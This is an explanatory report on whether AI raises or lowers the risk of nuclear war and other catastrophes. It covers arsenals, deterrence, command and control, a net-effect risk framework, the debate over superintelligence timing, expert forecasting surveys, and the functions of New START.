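# Does AI raise or lower the risk of nuclear war and other catastrophes, and what does the loss of arms control change?

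## Nuclear weapons, arms control and the AI systems in question

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Nine states have them, and a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, could kill a large share of humanity. Starting in the early 1970s, the United States negotiated a series of limits on both arsenals with the Soviet Union and later Russia, the last of which lapsed in February 2026. Meanwhile, armed forces have been adding artificial intelligence to the sensors, planning tools and weapons that surround nuclear forces, and companies have been selling general-purpose AI systems that help with almost any kind of scientific work.

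Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or cripples civilisation. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made example, and others include engineered pandemics and ecological collapse. AI could plausibly make each more or less likely. To judge which, a reader needs to know what the arsenals contain, how a nuclear attack would come about, what the treaties limit, and which AI systems are involved.

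### Who has nuclear weapons, and how many

The most widely used public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from a small group of analysts who publish through two organisations. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Roughly 2,440 of those are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles, meaning that armed forces could use them. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads count as deployed because they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in central storage and would need some preparation before use.

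Nuclear weapons are also classified separately as strategic or tactical (non-strategic). Strategic weapons travel on long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and tactical weapons travel on shorter-range systems such as fighter aircraft. The names describe range and role and are a poor guide to explosive power. One American submarine warhead, a strategic weapon, yields about 8 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), while the tactical bomb that the United States keeps in Europe can yield up to 50. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists deployed strategic and tactical warheads separately; the Federation of American Scientists has since updated the page to 2026.

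| State | Deployed strategic | Deployed tactical | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 0 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,670 | 100 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | – | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | – | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | – | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | – | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
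| Pakistan | 0 | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 3,912 | 100 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Russia's entry for deployed tactical weapons is zero because it declares that it keeps all of its tactical warheads in central storage. It has about 1,794, by far the largest such force. The United States has around 200, of which 100 to 120 are at air bases in Europe. Some of the smaller entries are close to guesswork. The figure of 12 Indian warheads is based on a judgement that one submarine may sometimes carry armed missiles on patrol, and the figure of 34 Chinese warheads is based partly on private remarks by American officials.

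The world total of nuclear warheads is far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, and it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, though part of that increase comes from a revised estimate of Russia's force. China is expanding its arsenal fastest. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have about a quarter of what Russia or the United States has now. Arsenals are also becoming harder for outsiders to track, because the United Kingdom and France have stopped publishing figures and the end of the last US–Russian treaty removed a source of official data.

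### Deterrence, second strike and counterforce

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making the expected punishment outweigh any gain. For that to work against a nuclear-armed enemy, some weapons must survive the enemy's best attempt to destroy them. Retaliating with the surviving weapons is called a second strike. States protect this ability by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos, or keeping them ready to launch before an attack lands.

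Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and their command instead of cities. It is attractive because it might limit the damage of a war that seems unavoidable. But when one side can do it well, the other side fears that it must use its weapons or lose them.

Missiles with several separately aimed warheads make that problem worse. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile. One fires 20 missiles, sending 200 warheads, two at each enemy silo. If the attack works, the victim loses all 100 missiles and their 1,000 warheads, while the attacker still has 80 missiles. If each missile carried only one warhead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker owns. The single-warhead case therefore has much more crisis stability, which is analysts' term for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in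 a crisis.

Real forces are more mixed. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has 400 warheads on land-based missiles, one per missile, along with about 970 on submarines and 300 at bomber bases. An enemy knows where the silos and bases are but not where the submarines at sea are, so the American second strike depends mainly on the submarines. States with smaller forces have less to spare. Pakistan has no operational missile submarine, and India is still building up its missile submarine fleet.

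### From the sensor to the order

A state can also avoid losing its silo missiles by firing them once sensors indicate an attack, before the incoming warheads arrive. This is called launch on warning. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this, and they have nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. France has no such policy. China appears to be building the ability to launch on warning, although it still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

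Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American version is the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject, it has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

A warning begins when infrared satellites detect a missile launch. Ground radars then pick up the missile in flight, and a central system combines the data from both to assess whether an attack is under way. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two independent sources that work on different physical principles must report the attack, so that a fault in one kind of sensor cannot alone produce a confirmed warning. The assessment goes to the president and military leaders, who confer.

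The president alone decides whether to launch US nuclear weapons. A Brookings (2020) reference sheet describes the steps that would follow. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. An official confirms that the order came from the president. Strategic Command then passes it to the crews on land and at sea, who run their own checks before launching.

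All of this has to happen within the flight time of a missile. The Congressional Research Service's earlier *Defense Primer* (2021) on command and control of nuclear forces gives about 30 minutes for a missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the American coast. After subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment, communication and the launch procedure, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. According to the US Defense Department, China's system is meant to detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

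These minutes limit a president only if he or she wants to retaliate before the attack lands, which no rule requires. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that critics think sole authority combined with the option of launching on warning invites miscalculation, while defenders answer that American forces can survive a first strike, so a president can wait. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, agrees that a president can always wait but adds that waiting could sometimes leave the country worse off, for instance if the attack wrecked its forces or its command. The disagreement is about how much the silo missiles and the command network matter to a president who would still have submarines. On the numbers above, the silos hold about a quarter of deployed American strategic warheads.

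In Russia and France, as in the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike, whereas China may require a collective decision. China and India have traditionally stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles. Fitting them takes time, which makes a hasty launch on a false alarm much harder.

### Two kinds of agreement

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, along with any compliance checks the parties accept. Two kinds of arms control matter for nuclear risk, and they serve different purposes.

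In the first kind, states that already have nuclear weapons cap their arsenals. New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, limited their deployed strategic warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. The treaty provided for verification, or checking that each party complies, through inspections, regular exchanges of data, and each side's own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* records that Russia's September 2022 declaration under the treaty listed 1,549 strategic warheads on 540 missiles and bombers.

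New START did not limit tactical weapons or warheads in storage, and it bound only Russia and the United States. By independent 2026 estimates, the two countries together have 8,100 usable warheads, of which fewer than 3,500 are deployed strategic warheads. The treaty counted fewer still, because its rules largely ignored bomber weapons that the estimates include. Its lapse in 2026 therefore removed a cap on less than half of the two stockpiles, though it was the part most ready for use.

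The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main agreement on proliferation, the acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that lack them. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and nearly every other country has joined as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons will not build nuclear forces if the states that have them move towards disarmament. Members meet about every five years to review progress. Their conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

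The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons comply with the treaty through safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The hard part of making a bomb is getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both can come from facilities that also serve civilian reactors. A state therefore keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors visit, take measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anything has moved between visits. If the accounts and the measurements disagree, the agency asks the state to explain. Safeguards do not involve counting warheads, and they do not limit the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers.

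### The AI systems in question

"AI" covers several quite different tools here, and a claim that holds for one may be false of another.

Image and signal classifiers sort data into categories. Engineers train a classifier on many labelled examples, such as satellite photographs with and without missile launchers, until it can score how likely a new photograph is to contain one. Someone then chooses the score above which the system flags a photograph. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also flags more ordinary lorries. The same technique works on sonar recordings, radar returns and seismic traces, and both arms inspectors and military staff who select targets can use it.

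Data-fusion and targeting tools combine many such streams. They might match a radar track, a photograph and an intercepted radio signal to one vehicle and estimate where it is now. Some also propose which weapon should strike it. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, expect such tools to strengthen conventional weapons that already have some counterforce use. They also think that large, varied arsenals will stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller forces may become more exposed.

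Decision-support systems help commanders and political leaders understand a situation and make decisions. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three functions: describing what is happening, predicting what will happen, and recommending what to do. Some predictions are much more reliable than others. A program that computes where a ballistic missile will land uses physics, but one that forecasts whether a government means to attack has to infer intentions from behaviour, and there is little reason to trust it as much. Newer decision-support systems use language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and, with tools, carry out tasks. Their fluent prose makes them easy to consult and may lead users to overrate them. Armed forces had already encountered automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, in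 automated weapons before language models existed.

General-purpose models are language models that companies sell for all kinds of work, including science. They matter less in command posts than in laboratories and offices, where they might help someone design a centrifuge, plan an experiment on a virus, or look for undeclared facilities. By late 2026, the strongest models can carry out software and research tasks that take a skilled person many hours, with little supervision, and have solved research-level problems in mathematics. There is much less evidence on how much they help someone who has to handle physical materials.

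It is uncertain how much of this has entered nuclear command, because every nuclear-armed state keeps such systems secret. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is usually assumed to be used mostly for supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. American policy also requires a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

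But AI outside the nuclear system can still affect it. Many missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the same satellites may warn of both kinds of attack. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles, and both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. An AI tool that picked targets for a strike like that could threaten a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if the tool had no formal connection to them.

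The main question is whether AI adds more to the risk of catastrophe than it takes away. AI could raise the risk in several separate ways. It could expose hidden forces to a first strike, hurry or mislead leaders in a crisis, push more states towards larger arsenals, and give more people the means to make nuclear or biological weapons. Similar tools could also lower the risk by giving better warning, catching cheating on agreements, speeding up vaccine development and helping to limit ecological damage. The loss of arms control would matter even without AI, but it may also change AI's effects by leaving rivals with fewer limits and less knowledge of each other. A further question is whether AI-assisted verification could make up for some of that loss without a treaty.

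## What a net effect on catastrophic risk means, and what has been estimated

People who disagree about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely are often thinking of different scenarios, so both sides could be right. One person may be thinking of a crisis a few years from now in which software misreads a radar track, and another of the second half of the century, when AI might make it nearly impossible to cheat on a treaty.

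The net effect of AI on catastrophic risk is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk in a stated comparison world without it, over a stated period. If R₁(T) is the probability of a catastrophe within T years in the world with AI, and R₀(T) is the same probability in the comparison world, then the net effect is R₁(T) − R₀(T). A positive number means that AI has raised the risk. Choosing the comparison world, the period and the harm is hard, and nobody can check a claim that leaves one of them out.

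### Choosing the comparison

"A world without AI" can mean a world that never invented AI, one where progress stopped this year, or one where companies sell AI freely but armed forces keep it out of nuclear command. A world frozen at this year's technology already contains good image classifiers and targeting software, so a comparison with it leaves out whatever harm those tools do now. A comparison with a world that never had AI would include that harm, but nobody can return to that world or know what its governments would have done. For practical decisions, the most useful comparison is with a world that some government or company could still bring about.

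The two worlds also have to match in everything except AI. New START has lapsed in the real world, so it has to have lapsed in the comparison world as well. Otherwise AI gets the blame for what the treaty's end did. But the loss of the treaty may still change how much harm AI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of nuclear war looks like this:

| | Treaty in force | No treaty |
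|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| With AI | 0.25% | 0.375% |

In this example, AI adds 0.05 of a percentage point to the annual risk while the treaty holds and 0.125 once it has gone. Losing the treaty adds 0.05 on its own. A further 0.075 appears only when both happen, perhaps because rivals who no longer exchange data have to guess what the other side's new software can do. Someone who studied AI only with the treaty in force, and the treaty's loss only without AI, would miss that 0.075.

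AI's net effect also depends on which harm is counted. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked specialists about nuclear attacks that kill more than 10 million people within five years. That is about 0.1% of humanity, far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. They point out that the best ways to prevent any nuclear use may differ from the best ways to prevent the largest wars. For instance, a targeting tool might make a limited strike more tempting but leave the victim with fewer warheads to fire back. It would then raise the risk of nuclear use but might lower the risk of the largest wars. Adding nuclear war, pandemics and ecological collapse together creates the same problem, since AI could raise one risk and lower another.

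### The argument that AI makes things worse

The case for a negative balance has five steps.

1. AI raises the yearly chance of catastrophe through some channels, such as exposing hidden nuclear forces to a first strike.
2. AI lowers that chance through others, such as better warning.
3. The harmful uses spread without anyone's agreement, while many of the helpful ones need agreements or working institutions.
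4. Those agreements and institutions are weakening.
5. So on the present course, AI raises catastrophic risk on balance.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2 as they stand, because neither gives a size. Steps 3 and 4 carry the argument.

There is good reason to believe step 3. A state can secretly track another's missile launchers by buying satellite images and training a classifier, but an inspector who wants to use the same classifier needs a treaty that gives her access, or at least one that defines a violation. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, add that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it works badly, because the rival only has to believe that it works. They suspect that a system that nearly works might be worse than one that works.

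Step 3 has plenty of exceptions, though. A government can improve its own early-warning sensors without asking anyone, a company can design a vaccine, and an intelligence agency can search its own satellite pictures for secret facilities. Some harmful uses need large organisations too. Step 3 is a tendency, and its strength varies by technology.

Institutions can also fall behind without anyone weakening them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy,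 who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within a single day would have led the Americans to a much riskier course. The paper does not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and it suggests building AI tools that help people make decisions and reach agreements. People would have to adopt those tools in time for them to help.

Step 4 needs care because whether it is true doesn't depend on AI. The end of New START and the failed Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences raise the risk with or without AI, so most of that increase cancels out when we subtract the risk without AI from the risk with it. The increase counts towards AI's net effect only where an agreement would have made AI safer or more useful, as in the bottom row of the table above.

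Even if the first four steps are true, the fifth doesn't strictly follow, because the helpful uses that need no agreement might still outweigh all the harmful ones. Showing that the harms are larger takes evidence about each channel. The conclusion also assumes "the present course", which governments could change by rebuilding the institutions, and it depends on a time period that this form of the argument doesn't specify.

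### How risk adds up over time

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If H(T) is the sum of the yearly hazard rates up to year T, the probability that the event happens at some point in those years is

R(T) = 1 − e^(−H(T)).

When H(T) is small, R(T) is only slightly smaller. Ten years at 0.25% a year give H = 2.5% and R = 2.47%. The gap grows over long periods because a first catastrophe can happen only once.

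A small yearly risk therefore adds up to a large total risk if it persists. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to flying. If each flight has a 1% chance of a long delay, someone who takes 100 flights will probably have at least one (the formula gives about 63%). But if the yearly risk started at 0.25% and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 3.5%.

This example of how AI could change the hazard of a nuclear catastrophe uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. Without AI, the hazard stays at 0.25% a year. With AI, it is 1.5 times as high for ten years, while armed forces adopt immature tools and rivals react. It then falls to half the original level for the next twenty years, as better warning and verification take hold.

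| Years from now | Cumulative risk without AI | Cumulative risk with AI | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 3.7% | +1.2 points |
| 20 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0 |
| 30 | 7.2% | 6.1% | −1.2 points |

So, under the same assumptions about what it does, AI raises the risk of catastrophe over ten years, leaves it unchanged over twenty and lowers it over thirty. Two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the risk if one considered the period to 2036 and the other the period to 2056.

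If AI multiplies the hazard by a for the first s years and by b afterwards, with b below 1, the cumulative risks with and without AI break even after s(a − b)/(1 − b) years. In the example, that is 10 × 1.0/0.5 = 20 years. The result is very sensitive to b. If the hazard later falls only a tenth below its original level, so that b is 0.9, break-even takes 60 years. If it never falls below that level, there is no break-even.

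Most of what anyone can observe now is about the early years, such as the tools armed forces are buying and how those tools fail. The later reduction is a forecast about technology and politics that do not exist yet. People who think AI is good on balance over a long enough period might be right, but they are relying more on the part of the calculation with the least evidence. A catastrophe in year 5 also counts the same as one in year 25 in the table's bottom row, although the earlier one takes twenty more years of life from its victims and leaves nobody the time to put things right.

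### The case for reaching advanced AI sooner

The most serious argument on the other side starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Each year in which nuclear-armed states point missiles at each other adds to the chance of a war, and each year without a way to deflect asteroids adds to the chance of an impact. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as switching on a powerful new technology. The speed of the transition may change how dangerous it is, but the danger doesn't return every year afterwards.

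One argument is that sufficiently capable AI could end or greatly reduce several risks that accumulate over time, including nuclear war. The AI in this argument is usually superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans in nearly every field. The sooner it reduced those risks, the fewer years the world would be exposed to them, so delaying AI for safety's sake would also mean more years of nuclear danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that superintelligence could itself be a major source of risk, up to human extinction. Any estimate of AI's net effect has to include this transition risk.

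Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, addresses a different question, which is when to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his models, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often the better choice. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

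But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about what would be best for people alive now. They will all die eventually, and superintelligence might cure much of what kills them, so a gamble on it could be worth taking for them even if it made a catastrophe more likely. In a note on the web version, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set that aside. The paper therefore cannot show whether AI raises or lowers catastrophic risk overall. The older distinction bears on that question more directly, but applies only under certain conditions.

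One condition is that AI removes more accumulated risk than the transition to it adds. Let q be the one-off probability that the transition itself causes a catastrophe. The chance of getting through T years safely is then (1 − q) × e^(−H(T)). In the thirty-year example, any q above about 1.2% cancels the gain. If AI instead ended the nuclear hazard at once and for good, that would justify a q of up to about 7% over thirty years, or 22% over a century. These limits would rise if AI also removed other accumulating risks, such as natural pandemics. The argument can therefore justify a substantial transition risk, but only for someone who is confident that AI would nearly eliminate the old dangers permanently.

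It is hard to be that confident about nuclear war. An asteroid is an engineering problem, but the nuclear hazard comes from governments that choose to keep weapons and sometimes threaten to use them. A superintelligent system might design excellent sensors or a fair treaty, but a president could still refuse both. Geist and Lohn thought the concept of superintelligence was of limited use for thinking about nuclear strategy, because such a system would make the world unrecognisable and either save or destroy humanity.

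Waiting may also make the transition safer. At a hazard of 0.25% a year, a year's delay adds about a quarter of a percentage point of nuclear risk. If a year of safety research lowers q by more than that, say from 5% to 4.5%, the delay reduces the overall risk. At lower estimates of the nuclear hazard, a smaller reduction in q is enough to justify waiting, so nuclear war is a weaker reason to hurry.

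The case for speed also assumes that the old hazard depends on calendar time. Some of it probably does, since sensors produce false alarms every year regardless of how fast technology advances. But crises also come from new weapons and shifts in power, and faster technological progress would cause more of those each year. To that extent, speed would bring the same dangers closer together and leave less time to handle each one.

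Finally, somebody has to be able to choose the pace. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Above a certain market size, the firms in the model race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but whether they make its arrival more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. The firms in the model are much simpler than real ones, but the result does show that q is not a fixed property of the technology. A plan to move fast and then pause before full use needs competitors who will also pause, or rules that make them.

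### Building the protection first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of holding back technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. It is appealing because people can agree on the order in which technologies should arrive before settling whether AI is good or bad on balance.

In the hazard example, the gain comes from having protective tools in place during the dangerous years. If they halved the hazard throughout that decade, from 0.375% to 0.1875% a year, the thirty-year risk would fall from 6.1% to about 4.3%. Moving the ten dangerous years to the end would lower the risk along the way, but the total would still reach 6.1% by year 30, because the yearly hazards add up to the same amount in any order.

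Technologies are hard to sort into protective and dangerous, because inspectors and targeting staff can use the same classifier, and tools that expose a secret weapons programme may have counterparts that help to hide one. The order in which they arrive is also hard to control. At one of the workshops behind Geist and Lohn's paper, participants suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. If so, the net effect depends largely on how long the counter takes to arrive and whether people trust it once it exists. For example, if a submarine fleet becomes easier to find, a decoy that will be ready in ten years does little to reassure its operators now.

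Differential development works best when a protective tool has few dangerous uses and one country can build it alone. For example, a government can make its warning system more resistant to false alarms without anyone's consent, and its rivals benefit too. When the protection requires joint inspections or shared data, differential development faces the same obstacle as in step 3 of the negative argument.

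### What experts have estimated

Nobody seems to have published a credible figure for R₁ − R₀. The existing judgements are about the overall danger, AI's possible roles, and particular policies.

The Doomsday Clock is the best known of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Manhattan Project scientists, has used it since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to man-made catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026, the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the closest setting to midnight so far.

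The nuclear reasons the board gave included three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the growth of China's arsenal, American plans for missile interceptors in space, and the approaching end of New START. It also cited record carbon dioxide levels, weaker public health agencies, and mirror life (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that might evade natural defences). On AI, it worried about the design of new pathogens, military use by the United States, Russia and China, disinformation, and the Trump administration's decision to revoke an earlier order on AI safety.

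This is useful as a list of what well-informed people fear, and it in effect endorses steps 1 and 4. It can't give a net effect. Moving the clock from 89 to 85 seconds would not correspond to any defined change in probability. The board considers nuclear, biological, climate and AI dangers together and does not publish a separate setting for each. Its main statement also mentions AI only as a danger, so its stated reasons omit the benefits in step 2.

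The workshops that Geist and Lohn describe did try to isolate AI's effect. RAND, an American research organisation, held three of them in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear policy, AI research, government and industry. The organisers asked how AI might stabilise or destabilise nuclear relations by 2040. At the first workshop, participants worked through four invented futures, including one in which New START collapsed and Russia gained a clear nuclear advantage by the early 2030s. They then looked for uses of AI that nuclear states might want in each future. Later sessions covered tracking hidden missiles, AI advisers for leaders in a crisis, and arms control.

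Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage stability, but they disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into named camps. Complacents doubted that anyone would build AI good enough to upset the nuclear balance. Alarmists thought such AI might be possible and wanted AI kept out of nuclear war altogether. Subversionists stressed that an enemy could trick or hack such a system, which might strengthen or weaken stability. One group, dominated by nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could make retaliatory forces trackable. Another group, which included a leading machine-learning expert, replied that the target state could fool the software.

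Some participants saw large benefits. A reliable AI adviser might reduce human error, and one subgroup suggested that AI could one day run an arms-control regime by itself, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations. According to RAND's announcement, carried in domain-b's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, AI that still makes mistakes might eventually make fewer than people do. The pattern is similar to the worked example's, with a dangerous early period and a possible later gain. But the workshops produced no probabilities and took place before language models became useful, so they are now most valuable as a record of which arguments experts found plausible at the time.

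In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters about the adoption of AI in nuclear command systems. The forecasters worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform that picks them for their track records. The median forecaster gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028, and that public reports would confirm it by 2038. For China the figure was 15%. These figures depend heavily on whether adoption would stay secret. One forecaster thought China was 70% likely to do it but only 15% likely to be found out, which gives a combined chance of about 10%. Even a perfect forecast of adoption would not show whether adoption made war more likely, because using a neural network to filter noise from a sensor signal counted as adoption just as much as using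 one to choose targets.

The study by Williams and colleagues is the best attempt so far to put probabilities on nuclear catastrophe itself. They worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and Open Nuclear Network. They first interviewed experienced nuclear specialists to find the questions on which experts disagree. Between March and August 2024, they ran two surveys with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have beaten experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting contests. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

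The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, those figures imply risks of roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Williams and colleagues also collected forecasts from earlier surveys. The yearly figures for 2024 in this table use the same calculation.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
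|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 nuclear experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by nuclear weapons by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
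| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The 2022 figures come from a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about several catastrophic risks. Its threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is the closest in the table to catastrophic risk as defined here. Only the 2005 forecast's ten-year period has ended, and no nuclear attack happened in that time. A 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack, so this outcome is weak evidence about whether the experts were too worried.

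The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mostly from questions that resolve within six months, and nobody has shown that this skill extends to forecasts twenty years ahead. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 18.5% or more, roughly a twentyfold spread in the implied hazard. AI would have to change the risk a great deal for its effect to stand out against that disagreement. The sample leaned towards the United States and Western Europe and had few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, where much of the danger lies.

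The 5% is R₁, a forecast for the real world with whatever AI the participants expected. Williams and colleagues did not ask for R₀, the risk in a world without AI, so no one can subtract it from R₁ to find AI's net effect. In their written reasons, participants with high forecasts often mentioned new military technology, but they did not quantify its effect.

The survey came closest to estimating a net effect with a question about policy. Under the proposed policy, the five recognised nuclear powers would jointly work out how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and agree to a moratorium on high-risk uses there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. None of them thought it would raise the risk, and about a fifth of the experts expected no effect.

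The question behind the 20% estimate was too narrow to measure AI's share of the nuclear danger. It covered one channel, AI inside nuclear command, and left out AI that finds submarines, speeds up conventional war or helps a new state build a bomb. It also covered only the removal of a danger, so the estimate doesn't account for AI's benefits. Part of the 20% could come from five rivals writing a joint framework, which might reduce the danger whatever its subject.

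Other answers suggest that the experts worried more about politics than technology. The median expert's forecast would triple if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year, and more than double if China invaded Taiwan. Learning that missile submarines had become significantly easier to detect would leave the median forecast unchanged, although many participants would raise or lower theirs. This is evidence against one of the channels in step 1. If AI does raise the risk substantially, these answers fit better with AI making wars between nuclear powers more likely or harder to contain. But participants were saying how they would update their forecasts on the news, which is different from saying what the event would cause.

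Survey participants estimated each policy's causal effect on the risk, ignoring anything its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. A secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states came out best. The median expert estimated that it would reduce the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster estimated 15%. Reviews came close behind, with each government looking for ways its own weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The median expert estimated that all six general policies together would halve the risk.

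The experts expected little of this to happen. They gave the communications network and the reviews a 15% chance each, the limits on AI 20%, and a treaty to stop producing material for bombs 5%. Superforecasters gave the limits on AI 9%. These forecasts support the idea in step 3 that helpful measures stall when they need agreement. The reviews are a partial exception because each government could carry out its own, but hardly anyone expected all nine to do so.

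The survey also asked a much smaller group about arms control. The 25 experts who considered a successor to New START gave a median estimate that it would reduce risk by 20%, the same as for limits on AI in nuclear command. Their median estimate of the chance of getting such a treaty was also 20%. Williams and colleagues advise caution with such small groups, and different people assessed the treaty and the AI limits, so the matching reductions may be a coincidence. The experts answered in 2024, while New START was still formally in force. They had to leave out any improvement in relations that a new treaty might signal, so the 20% reduction is a rough guess at the effect of the treaty's limits and checks alone.

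## What the arms-control treaties did, and what their lapse changes

The 25 experts who thought a successor to New START would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth had to judge the treaty as a whole. But New START had four functions, which ended at different times. It capped deployed weapons, gave each side information about the other's forces, made those forces predictable for years ahead, and provided a standing channel for disputes.

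### The four functions

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *The Aftermath* that the limit on unused launchers was meant to stop either side from keeping a stock of empty launchers that it could quickly load. To stay within these limits, the United States closed four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines and rewired 30 of its 76 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

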